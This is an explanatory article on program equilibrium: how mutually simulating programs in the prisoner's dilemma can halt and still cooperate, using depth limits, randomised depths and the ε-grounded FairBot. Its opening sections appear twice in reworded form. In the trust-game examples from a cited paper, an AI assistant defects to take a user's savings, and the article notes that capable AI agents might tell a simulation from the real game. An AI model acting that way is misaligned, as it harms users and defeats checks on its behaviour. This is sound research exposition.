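# How programs that simulate each other can stop and still cooperate: depth limits and random stopping

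## Why do programs that simulate each other never finish?

Program equilibrium is a concept in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. It applies to games in which each player writes a computer program that receives the source code of the other players' programs and then moves on the player's behalf. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, suggest that such games could model dealings between AI agents, smart contracts or institutions with open rules. The games are attractive mainly because cooperation can hold in them where it collapses in ordinary play. A program can base its move on what the other program would do, and the obvious way to find out is to run it, but if both programs do this, neither ever reaches a decision.

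### The prisoner's dilemma, played by programs

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. Caspar Oesterheld, who wrote or co-wrote much of the theory, described it in a 2026 interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, as a choice between raising one's own payoff by 1 and raising the other player's by 3. That gives these payoffs, with player 1's first:

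| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting brings a player 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection therefore "strictly dominates" cooperation, in the terminology of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, and two players who each look after their own payoff get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone.

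In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the opponent's code as input and outputs an action. A(B) denotes the action that program A plays when it receives the code of program B. The outcome is the pair A(B) and B(A), and the table above gives the payoffs. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one.

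The simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, write each of them as a one-line Python function. If these were the only two programs available, the players would be playing the ordinary game, since CooperateBot earns 0 against DefectBot and DefectBot earns 4. Two DefectBots remain an equilibrium whatever other programs are available, because nothing earns more than 1 against DefectBot. Access to source code therefore doesn't force anyone to cooperate, but it does add equilibria. The forum post *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* points out that some of these lead to pairs of actions that are not equilibria of the underlying game, such as mutual cooperation.

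### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The oldest program that achieves this compares texts:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if the opponent's code is identical to mine: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

McAfee in 1984 and Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, first came up with CliqueBot, and Rubinstein in 1998 and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, reinvented it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) gave it its name in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. CliqueBot needs its own source code to compare with the other program's. Most authors assume that it has this code, but a programmer can also write it so that it reproduces its own text.

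Two CliqueBots form an equilibrium because neither player can gain by switching to another program. If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the remaining CliqueBot finds a mismatch and defects, so the deviating player gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, both worse than 3. Tennenholtz then used the same method, comparing texts and punishing a mismatch, to prove a folk theorem, a general result about which payoffs program equilibria can reach.

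This solves the problem mathematically, but it is hard to imagine two people relying on it. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld points out that the comparison fails if one program has an extra space somewhere in its code, or if one author writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" while the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Both programs then defect, and the players get 1 each even though they had the same idea and the same intentions. They can avoid this by agreeing on the exact text beforehand, which is easy if they are in contact but almost hopeless if they write their programs independently, perhaps years apart, as parts of much larger systems.

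One could give the program a list of acceptable texts instead of a single one. Barasz and colleagues find this patch inelegant because someone still has to work out in advance, outside the program, who belongs on the list. Looser comparisons have a worse problem, which is that a program can pass them and still defect. Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winning program contained the right words and defected anyway.

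All of these methods look at how the opponent's program is written, but the player cares about how it acts. Extra spaces and the order of clauses would make no difference to a program that judged its opponent by behaviour. Cooper and colleagues say a main advantage of programs that work by simulation is that they treat two opponents that act the same in the same way. Researchers call equilibria of this kind "robust", but the word has no agreed formal definition. A pair of CliqueBots is as good as anything that came later if the only test is Nash equilibrium. I think most readers will find examples like the extra space sufficient to make the case against CliqueBots.

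## Why do programs that simulate each other never finish?

Program equilibrium is a concept in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. It applies to games in which each player writes a computer program to play on their behalf, and each program receives the source code of the other players' programs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, suggest that these games could model dealings between AI agents, smart contracts or institutions with open rules. The main attraction of such games is that cooperation can hold in them where it collapses in ordinary play. A program can base its move on what the other program would do, and the obvious way to find that out is to run the other program. If both programs do this, neither ever reaches a decision.

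### The prisoner's dilemma, played by programs

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. Caspar Oesterheld, who wrote or co-wrote much of the theory, described it in an interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, as a choice between raising one's own payoff by 1 and raising the other player's by 3. That gives these payoffs, with player 1's first:

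| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 4 instead of 3, and if the other player defects, it earns 1 instead of 0. Defection therefore "strictly dominates" cooperation, in the terminology of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, so two players who each look after their own payoff end up with 1 apiece when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone.

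In a program game, the players submit programs that play the original game for them. Each program takes the opponent's code as input and outputs an action. A(B) denotes the action that program A plays when it receives program B's code. The outcome is the pair A(B) and B(A), and the table above gives the payoffs. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one.

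The simplest programs ignore their input. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, write each as a Python function with a single instruction. If these were the only two programs available, the players would be playing the ordinary game, since CooperateBot earns 0 and DefectBot earns 4 when the two meet. Two DefectBots remain an equilibrium whatever other programs are available, because no program earns more than 1 against DefectBot. Access to source code therefore doesn't force anyone to cooperate, but it does add equilibria. According to the forum post *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, some of these lead to pairs of actions, such as mutual cooperation, that are not equilibria of the underlying game.

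### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The oldest program that achieves this compares texts:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if the opponent's code is identical to CliqueBot's code: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

According to Oesterheld (2022), *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, McAfee (in 1984) and Howard (in 1988) first came up with this program, and Rubinstein (in 1998) and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, arrived at it again. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) named it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. The program needs its own source code for the comparison. Theorists usually assume it has the code, though a programmer can also write the program so that it reproduces its own text.

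Two CliqueBots form an equilibrium. If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the remaining CliqueBot finds a mismatch and defects, so the deviating player gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating, both worse than 3. Tennenholtz went on to use the same method, comparing texts and punishing a mismatch, to prove a folk theorem, a general result about which payoffs program equilibria can reach.

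This works mathematically, but it is hard to imagine two people relying on it, because any difference between the programs' text makes the comparison fail. Oesterheld's examples in the interview with Filan are an extra space in the code, or one author writing "if equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" while the other writes "if different, defect, otherwise cooperate". Both programs then defect, and the players get 1 each even though they had the same idea and the same intentions. They can avoid this by agreeing on the exact text beforehand, which is easy if they are in contact but nearly impossible if they write their programs independently, perhaps at different times, as parts of much larger systems.

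One could give the program a list of acceptable texts instead of a single one. Barasz and colleagues reject this as brittle too, since someone outside the program still has to decide in advance who belongs on the list. Looser comparisons have a worse problem, because a program can pass them and still defect. Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which some entries searched the opponent's code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

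All of these methods look at how the opponent's program is written, but what matters to the player is how it acts. A program that judged its opponent by behaviour would not be affected by a stray space in the opponent's code. Cooper and colleagues consider this a main advantage of simulation-based programs, which treat two opponents the same way if they act the same. Researchers call equilibria of this kind "robust", but the word has no agreed formal definition, as Oesterheld concedes about his own papers. A pair of CliqueBots meets the standard of Nash equilibrium as well as any later proposal does, so the case against it rests on examples like the extra space.

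### Running the opponent

Tennenholtz built his argument on an old observation of John von Neumann's, that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. CliqueBot treats the opponent's program as a file. The alternative is to treat it as instructions and carry them out:

```
NaiveSimulator(opponent):
    run the opponent on NaiveSimulator's code
    play whatever action comes back
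```

The naive simulator works very well against opponents that don't simulate, and each game ends after one simulation. It runs CooperateBot, gets "cooperate" back and cooperates, so both programs score 3. It runs DefectBot, gets "defect" back and defects, so both score 1. CliqueBot defects because the naive simulator isn't a copy of it, so the naive simulator defects too.

The naive simulator also gives its opponent a reason to cooperate. Because it copies the opponent's choice, the opponent gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Choosing at random doesn't improve on cooperating. If the opponent cooperates with probability *p*, the naive simulator independently cooperates with the same probability, so the opponent's expected payoff is 3*p*² + 4*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + 2*p*. This is largest when *p* is 1, so the opponent's best reply is to always cooperate. This incentive doesn't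 require the two programs to have identical text.

The trouble starts when both players have this good idea. Call the two copies A and B, and follow the calls:

```
A(B) runs B(A)
    B(A) runs A(B)
        A(B) runs B(A)
            B(A) runs A(B)
                ...
```

A can't act until its simulation of B returns an action. The simulated B can't return one until its own simulation of A does, and that simulated A is in the same position as the real A. The simulations therefore nest endlessly, and none of them ever returns. Barasz and colleagues mention this regress as the reason the "natural-seeming strategy" of simulation fails. On a real machine, every waiting run takes up memory, so the program eventually crashes.

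The two programs' rules are compatible. Each has the rule "do what the other does", so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the two rules, and nothing in either program picks one over the other. Other programs may have no consistent answer: if A copies B while B does the opposite of A, no pair of actions fits. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge had earlier proposed looking for consistent pairs of actions directly. Barasz and colleagues object that there may be several such pairs or none, so the proposal doesn't give a procedure that a program could follow.

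Two programs that simulate each other do sometimes finish. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program, here called the tester, that runs its opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does. When the tester plays the naive simulator, the calls soon end. The naive simulator runs the tester, and the tester runs the naive simulator on CooperateBot. That run calls CooperateBot, which cooperates, so the naive simulator and the tester cooperate too. But an opponent can easily fool the tester. If it recognises CooperateBot's code, cooperates with that program and defects against all others, it scores 4 against the tester. To learn how the opponent will act in the actual game, a program has to run the opponent on the program's own code, and that call leads to the regress.

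### Why a program cannot simply check for the loop

A program can't always avoid this problem by first checking whether the simulation would end and defecting if it wouldn't. The halting problem shows that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the run will stop. If such a checker existed, one could write a program that applies the checker to its own code and then does the opposite, stopping if the answer is "runs forever" and running forever if the answer is "stops". The checker would then be wrong about that program. A program can still detect particular loops, including the simple one above, but not every loop that an opponent's code might contain.

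Requiring each program in a tournament to halt against a copy of itself doesn't solve the problem either. For example, a program might cooperate if its opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise behave like the naive simulator. It halts immediately against a copy of itself. A second version that differs only by an extra space also halts immediately against its own copy. But when the two versions meet, each finds that the other's code is different and starts to simulate it, so neither finishes.

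So a theory of program games has to specify what happens when programs don't halt. Tennenholtz avoided the question by using a programming language without loops, in which every program halts. Such a language is enough for programs that compare each other's text, but the naive simulator can't be written in it. Work on simulation needs a richer language and has used two conventions for programs that don't halt.

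Cooper and colleagues leave the payoff undefined when programs don't halt. They call a program a best response if it does at least as well as every alternative that halts with probability 1 against the other players' submitted programs. Two naive simulators have no payoffs under this approach, so it makes no sense to ask whether they are in equilibrium. For more general programs, Cooper and colleagues add restrictions so that a player can't gain by deliberately failing to halt.

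The other convention assigns a default action to a program that never halts. Oesterheld's 2022 note allows for counting such a program as having defected. Two naive simulators then get 1 each. This is not an equilibrium, because either player could switch to CooperateBot and get 3, since the remaining naive simulator would copy its cooperation. The default settles the game's outcome, but each simulator is still waiting for a run that never returns an action, not even "defect". In practice, someone also has to set a time limit. Filan took part in a tournament that disqualified any program that ran for too long.

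### Two ways to stop

No outside rule makes the naive simulator cooperate with its copy, so the program itself has to change. Some programs don't simulate at all. Proof-based FairBot, for example, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. The two remedies that keep simulation, depth limits and random stopping, both end the chain of calls with a program that plays a fixed base action without simulating anyone.

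The first way to stop the simulation is a depth limit. A program carries a number, simulates the opponent's reply to a version of itself with the next lower number, and plays its base action when the number is zero. The second way is to stop at random. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that cooperates without simulating with some small probability ε, and otherwise does what the opponent does against it. Either way, the base action also determines which of the two consistent outcomes the programs reach. If the last program in a chain of copiers cooperates, every program above it cooperates too.

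A stopping rule must ensure that the programs halt when they play each other and that no opponent can gain by deviating from cooperation. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. CooperateBot always halts, but DefectBot scores 4 against it every time. The naive simulator gives its opponent no reason to defect, but it never halts when it plays a copy of itself. Meeting both requirements is harder because a program that stops simulating and cooperates is acting as a CooperateBot at that moment, and an opponent that could tell when this happens would defect.

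## What happens if simulation stops at a fixed depth?

The depth-limited FairBot, written F_k, ends the regress by counting down from k:

```
F_0(opponent):
    cooperate

F_k(opponent), where k is at least 1:
    run the opponent on the code of F_(k−1)
    play whatever action comes back
```

F_0 is CooperateBot. F_1 runs the opponent against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move, so it behaves like the tester described earlier. F_2 does the same with F_1 in place of CooperateBot, and so on. Unlike these programs, the naive simulator has no depth limit.

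When two copies of F_2 meet, player 1's move comes about like this:

```
F_2(F_2) runs F_2(F_1)
    F_2(F_1) runs F_1(F_1)
        F_1(F_1) runs F_1(F_0)
            F_1(F_0) runs F_0(F_0)
                F_0(F_0) cooperates
```

Player 1's F_2 runs player 2's F_2 and gives it the code of player 1's F_1. Player 2's F_2 then runs that F_1 on the code of its own F_1. This continues until the fourth simulation, which runs player 1's F_0. F_0 cooperates without running anything, and every program above it copies that answer. Player 2's move comes from a second chain of the same length, which ends at player 2's F_0.

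Other depths work the same way. Each pair of calls lowers both programs' remaining depths by one until the smaller reaches zero. If the smaller depth is m, neither program needs more than 2m + 1 nested simulations. F_3 and F_50 cooperate, so the players have to agree on much less than they would with CliqueBot. Only one of the two programs needs a depth limit. When the naive simulator meets F_k, F_k's countdown ends the chain of simulations and both programs cooperate.

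### Whose base action counts

All of this assumed that both chains end in cooperation. Let D_k be a program that works exactly like F_k except that its lowest version, D_0, defects. D_0 is DefectBot. If player 1 submits F_k and player 2 submits D_j, the result depends on which of them has the smaller number:

| Depths | F_k plays | D_j plays | Payoffs (F_k, D_j) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D_j is shallower | defect | defect | 1, 1 |
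| Equal | cooperate | defect | 0, 4 |
| D_j is deeper | cooperate | cooperate | 3, 3 |

If one player chooses a greater depth than the other, both chains end at the program with the smaller depth, so that program's base action determines both moves. For example, F_3 runs D_1 on F_2, D_1 runs F_2 on D_0, and F_2 runs D_0, which defects. If the depths are equal, each player's chain ends at that player's own lowest version, as in the trace of F_2, so each program plays its own base action.

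### Defecting only at the top

The middle row of the table shows that F_k is not an equilibrium program. If both players submit F_k, each gets 3. But either player can change one word in their program, the base action, and get 4 while the other gets 0.

The weakness doesn't depend on D_k in particular. F_k's move depends on what the opponent does against F_(k−1), while the payoffs depend on what the opponent does against F_k. An opponent can treat the two differently:

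```
TopLevelDefector(opponent):
    if the opponent is F_k: defect
    otherwise: cooperate
```

Suppose a program defects against F_k but cooperates with F_(k−1). F_k simulates the program playing against F_(k−1), gets "cooperate" back, and cooperates. In the actual game, the program receives F_k's code and defects. Increasing the depth doesn't prevent this, since even F_1000 loses to a program that singles out F_1000. Simulating the opponent's reply to F_k itself would detect the defection, but it would turn F_k back into the naive simulator.

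The exploit works only if it targets the right depth. A program that gets 4 against F_k must cooperate with F_(k−1), so it can't get more than 3 there. DefectBot gets only 1 against every F_k except F_0. Exploiting F_k is therefore harder for someone who doesn't know k, but a Nash equilibrium has to hold even against an opponent who does.

The same problem arises in repeated games with a known last round. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) recalls that if two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma 100 times, the only Nash equilibrium is to defect in every round. Both players defect in round 100 because no later round remains in which a defection could be punished. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

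Cooperation between depth-limited programs unravels in much the same way. Suppose player 2 switches from F_k to D_k. Player 1 now gets 0, but can get 3 again by switching to F_(k−1), because D_k cooperates with it. Player 2 then does better with D_(k−1), player 1 switches to F_(k−2), and so on until player 2 submits D_0, which is DefectBot. Player 1 can get at most 1 against DefectBot.

Kovarik and colleagues prove a closely related result for a different arrangement. In their model, a device simulates the whole interaction and shows both agents the outcome before they act, so the agents don't simulate each other separately. If the simulated agents have no such device of their own, mutual defection remains the only equilibrium outcome in the prisoner's dilemma, because agents who have just watched a simulation can tell that they are in the real game and that their action won't influence anyone.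 Nesting the simulations up to a fixed limit doesn't change this. The deepest simulation then corresponds to the first round of a repeated game and the real interaction to the last, but only the real interaction counts toward the agents' payoffs. With three simulations that are certain to run, the four "rounds" have weights of 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agents are in effect playing the original game.

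### When only one player simulates

The top-level exploit requires the opponent's program to act differently in the simulation and in the real game. F_k makes this easy because the opponent receives the code of F_(k−1) in the simulation and the code of F_k in the game. If only one player simulates, the other player's program doesn't need to receive any code, so the simulator can run it exactly as it will run in the game. Simulation then stops at depth one without a stopping rule.

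*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses this case. One player can pay a fixed cost to learn which action the other will take, and then plays the best reply to it. In the paper's main example, Alice considers letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If she trusts Bobble and the AI cooperates, each side gains $25,000. If the AI defects, Alice loses her $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. If she walks out, nobody gains or loses anything. Without simulation, Alice walks out in every Nash equilibrium, because Bobble would defect too often for her to profit from trusting it.

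Now Bobble shares part of the AI's source code, and for $7,000 Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox and find out what it will do. One might expect her to check every time and Bobble to cooperate every time, but that isn't stable. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust it blindly, and Bobble would then do better by defecting. Instead there is an equilibrium in which both sides randomise:

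- Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating. By defecting it gets $150,000 one time in six, which is also $25,000 on average, so it has no reason to prefer either.
- Bobble defects with probability 7%. Checking saves Alice $100,000 in 7% of cases, which is worth exactly the $7,000 it costs.

On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000, so both are better off than when she walks out. But the equilibrium in which she walks out still exists at any positive cost of simulation.

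Lowering the price of simulation makes Bobble more reliable without making Alice simulate more often. If the programmer charged $1,000, Alice would still simulate five times out of six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Bobble would defect only 1% of the time instead of 7%. Above $20,000, simulating is no longer worthwhile for Alice, and the cooperative equilibrium disappears.

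The main result on cooperation extends the example to what Kovařík and colleagues call generalised trust games. In these games, both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to an action openly and in advance. They prove that, subject to a technical condition on ties, every such game has an equilibrium with simulation that is better for both players than any equilibrium without it, as long as simulating lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount.

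The prisoner's dilemma is not a game of this kind. A simulator who learns that the other player will cooperate and then plays the best reply will defect, since defecting always yields 1 more. An open commitment by the other player doesn't change this, and the simulator has no reason to give up any payoff for the information. The naive simulator avoids this problem because whoever submits it has committed to copying instead of playing the best reply. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld notes that this commitment would be enough for cooperation if one player submitted the naive simulator first and the other saw it before choosing a program.

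One-sided simulation can also do harm. In another example from the 2023 paper, two people run a successful startup together, and one of them then locks the profits behind a password. Without simulation, the other partner doesn't dare to guess it. If simulation were cheap, that partner could predict the password and take the money. The first partner would then refuse to start the project, so both would prefer simulation to be too expensive to use.

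These results assume that the simulator learns the actual action, including the outcome of any random choice. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024) asked what happens if the simulator learns only the probabilities. In their version of the trust game, Alice and Bob gain $20,000 each from cooperation, and Bob gains $100,000 at Alice's expense if his robot defects. If Bob plans to submit a robot that always cooperates, he could instead submit one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice, having checked, would still trust it. He can lower the probability to about 83%, where trusting the robot gains her nothing on average. But then she can't recover the cost of checking, so she won't check, and the only equilibrium is again that she walks out.

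She can do better if she also has a safer, lower-stakes option. In the paper's example, partial trust earns each side $10,000 if the robot cooperates and costs her only $25,000 if it defects. She would switch from full to partial trust if the robot cooperated less than about 88% of the time, so Bob has a reason not to let the rate fall below that. If simulation is cheap enough, both sides profit. Unpredictable randomness also solves the password problem, because the simulator learns only that the password is random.

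The most demanding assumption in the one-sided model is that the simulated program can't tell a simulation from the real game, or can't act on the difference. The 2023 paper lists this assumption among its limitations and predicts that it will become harder to satisfy as situations grow more complicated and AI agents more capable. Another limitation is that the simulated party might hand over fake source code, or change the code after sharing it.

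### Drawing the depth at random

Bobble cooperates most of the time because it doesn't know whether Alice will check. A player who uses F_k can create similar uncertainty by choosing k at random, submitting F_k with probability p_k. Oesterheld describes such a scheme in the interview with Filan. The player picks at random from a hierarchy of programs that contain no randomness themselves. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot, the third cooperates if the opponent cooperates with the second, and so on.

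The opponent's program still receives F_k's code and can read the number in it, but it can no longer infer from that number that the game is real. If it receives the code of F_3, the player may have submitted F_3, or may have submitted F_4, which is now running a simulation. Oesterheld uses this to explain why one might cooperate even with CooperateBot, although defecting against it seems to have no downside. In this scheme, a program higher up may be simulating the game to see how the opponent treats CooperateBot.

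He doesn't say in the interview how likely each depth has to be, but the payoffs determine it. Take an opponent that cooperates at every level and consider a single change, so that it defects when it receives F_k. This has two effects:

- With probability p_k the player really did submit F_k. The opponent then gets 4 instead of 3, a gain of 1.
- With probability p_(k+1) the player submitted F_(k+1), which runs the opponent on F_k, sees it defect, and defects in the actual game. The opponent then gets 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3.

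The opponent's expected payoff therefore changes by

p_k − 3p_(k+1).

In this game, defecting always adds 1 to a player's own payoff and the other player's cooperation always adds 3, so the gain and the loss at one level don't depend on what the opponent does at other levels, and the changes at different levels add up. Cooperating at every level is a best reply exactly when p_k ≤ 3p_(k+1) for every k, which means each depth must be at least a third as likely as the one below it. If both players draw their depths from distributions that satisfy this condition, all their programs cooperate with one another and neither player can gain by changing, so the pair is an equilibrium.

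No distribution with a maximum depth satisfies the condition. If K is the greatest depth the player ever draws, then p_(K+1) is zero, so defecting against F_K gains p_K and loses nothing. This is the top-level exploit again, but the gain is now proportional to the probability of drawing K. The player can make that gain small in very different ways.

Suppose the player draws a depth from 0 to 19, each with probability 0.05. If the opponent defects at any level below 19, it gains 0.05 but loses 0.15, a net loss of 0.10. If it defects at level 19, it gains 0.05. The opponent's best reply is therefore to defect only at level 19, which gives it 3.05 and the player 2.85.

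Alternatively, each depth can be a third as likely as the one below it, up to a maximum of 5. The weights for depths 0 to 5 are then 243, 81, 27, 9, 3 and 1, which add up to 364. The opponent's gain from defecting at the top is 1/364, or about 0.003, and no other distribution with that maximum makes it smaller. Each further level cuts the gain to roughly a third, so with a maximum of 10 it would be about 0.00001.

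This looks like a great improvement on 0.05, but the player now submits F_0 two thirds of the time, and F_0 cooperates with anyone. At the levels below the top, the opponent's gain and loss from defecting cancel exactly, so the opponent has no reason to cooperate there either. DefectBot, which defects at every level, earns just as much as an opponent that defects only at the top, and it leaves the player with far less:

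| Distribution of depths | Probability of F_0 | Opponent's largest gain over 3 | DefectBot's payoff | Player's payoff against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, 0 to 19 | 5% | 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| Falling by a factor of 3, 0 to 5 | 66.8% | 0.003 | 3.003 | 0.33 |
| Halving, no maximum | 50% | none | 2.50 | 0.50 |

Equal weights seem safer to me in practice, even though they let an opponent gain more. An opponent can gain the 0.003 just by submitting the simplest possible program, but to gain the 0.05 it has to know that the maximum is 19 and write a program that defects only there. Even then, the player still gets 2.85 on average.

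The last row of the table shows a distribution that meets the condition. The player draws depth 0 with probability 1/2, depth 1 with probability 1/4, depth 2 with probability 1/8, and so on without a maximum. Each depth is half as likely as the one below it, which is more than the required third, so defecting at any level loses the opponent money. The player always draws a finite depth, so two such programs always halt when they meet. The average depth is only 1, but there is no fixed bound on how long the programs might run.

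The condition also assumes that the opponent believes the player is drawing from such a distribution. Oesterheld doubts that this belief would be sensible in an actual tournament, where most CooperateBots come from people who haven't thought much about the game and hardly anyone would submit the hierarchy. For a program that receives CooperateBot's code in such a tournament, p_0 is far more than three times p_1, so defecting is the better choice. He suggests that this might change if the program also knew who wrote its opponent, since a CooperateBot from someone who has published on program equilibrium would be more suspicious.

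Oesterheld compares the hierarchy to his ε-grounded FairBot, which also has no maximum depth but makes its random choice while it runs.

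## How does cooperating at random with a small probability end the regress?

The ε-grounded FairBot is the naive simulator with one line added at the top:

```
ε-grounded FairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε: cooperate
    otherwise: run the opponent on the code of ε-grounded FairBot
               and play whatever action comes back
```

The Greek letter ε (epsilon) stands for a small positive number such as 0.05. Unlike the programs in the hierarchy, the ε-grounded FairBot has no depth written into its code. It makes a new random draw every time it runs, and the chain of simulations continues until a draw ends it.

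The idea appeared on internet forums before it reached a journal. One commenter described a MimicBot, which cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise does to its opponent what the opponent does to it. Jessica Taylor described the same rule in a comment, apparently later, under the name NicerBot. Oesterheld developed it into the ε-grounded FairBot in his paper on robust program equilibrium, which cites Taylor's comment and was published online in 2018 and in print in 2019.

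Taylor's comment was about reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer queries about what programs will do, even programs that query the same oracle. NicerBot queries the oracle for the probability that its opponent will cooperate, then cooperates with that probability. It never runs the opponent, so there is no regress, but it still needs ε. If two programs only matched each other's probability of cooperating, any probability would be consistent, and the result would depend on the oracle, as Filan remarks in his interview with Oesterheld.

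When each NicerBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε, the only consistent outcome is that both always cooperate. Let *x* and *y* be the probabilities that two NicerBots defect against each other. Each can defect only when it doesn't cooperate outright, so *x* = (1 − ε)*y* and *y* = (1 − ε)*x*. Together these give *x* = (1 − ε)²*x*, which is true only if *x* is 0, and then *y* is 0 too. A program that actually runs its opponent also needs the same small probability to end the simulations.

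### Why two copies halt and cooperate

Suppose ε is 0.05, and each run draws a number between 0 and 1 and cooperates outright if the number is below 0.05. Call the two players' copies A and B. Player 1's move might come about like this:

```
A(B) draws 0.62 and runs B(A)
    B(A) draws 0.31 and runs A(B)
        A(B) draws 0.88 and runs B(A)
            B(A) draws 0.02 and cooperates
```

The last run cooperates without simulating anyone. The run above it copies that action, the next one up does the same, and A cooperates in the actual game.

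A chain reaches *n* simulations only if the first *n* runs all fail to stop. The draws are independent, so this happens with probability (1 − ε)^*n*. For ε = 0.05, that is about 60% for 10 simulations and 0.6% for 100. An endless chain would have to get past every *n*, so its probability is at most (1 − ε)^*n* for every *n*. This bound shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so an endless chain has probability zero and the program halts with probability 1, although a chain in which no draw ever falls below ε is still logically possible. Player 2's move comes from a second chain with its own draws, and the same argument applies to it.

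Every chain ends in a run that cooperates, and every other run passes this action on unchanged, so the length of the chain doesn't affect the outcome. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld describes this as applying a series of identity functions to "cooperate". The code also contains no instruction to defect. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* observes that the program can only defect if its opponent does. Between two copies, no run can be the first to defect, so the two players get 3 each in every game.

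This method depends on each run making a fresh random draw. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld represents chance as an extra input, an endless string of random bits. With ε = 1/16, the program cooperates immediately if the first four bits are all 0. If every simulation received the same string from its beginning, each would read the same four bits as the first run. With probability 15/16, those bits would not all be 0, so no run would stop and the regress would continue forever.

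### How large ε can be

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if no opponent can earn more than 3 against the ε-grounded FairBot. Let *d* be the probability that a given opponent defects when it receives the FairBot's code. The simulation gives the opponent this same code, so the simulated opponent also defects with probability *d*. The FairBot defects only if it runs the simulation and the simulated opponent defects, which happens with probability (1 − ε)*d*.

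In the standard payoffs, the FairBot's cooperation is worth 3 to the opponent, and the opponent's own defection is worth 1. The opponent's expected payoff is therefore

3(1 − (1 − ε)*d*) + *d* = 3 + *d*(1 − 3(1 − ε)).

The last bracket weighs the 1 that an opponent gains by defecting against the 3 that it loses when the FairBot copies the defection, which happens with probability 1 − ε. Defecting doesn't pay as long as the bracket is zero or negative, which means

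ε ≤ 2/3.

The formula holds however the opponent decides, because it depends only on how often the opponent defects. The opponent might ignore its input, compare texts, simulate or toss a coin. A program designed to run forever gains nothing if the rules count failing to halt as defecting. Whenever the FairBot simulates such an opponent, the FairBot doesn't halt either, so both programs count as defecting and the formula still holds.

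For ε = 0.05, the opponent's payoff is 3 − 1.85*d*, so it does best never to defect. At ε = 2/3, the payoff is 3 for every *d*. At ε = 0.8, DefectBot would earn 3.4. The ε-grounded FairBot in effect acts as CooperateBot with probability ε and as the naive simulator otherwise. When ε is above 2/3, it acts as CooperateBot so often that the opponent earns more by defecting.

The hierarchy leads to the same bound. Suppose the player chooses its depth by starting at 0 and, at each level, stopping with probability ε or otherwise moving up one level. Depth *k* then has probability ε(1 − ε)^*k*, so each depth is 1 − ε times as likely as the one below it. The hierarchy requires this ratio to be at least a third, so ε can't exceed 2/3.

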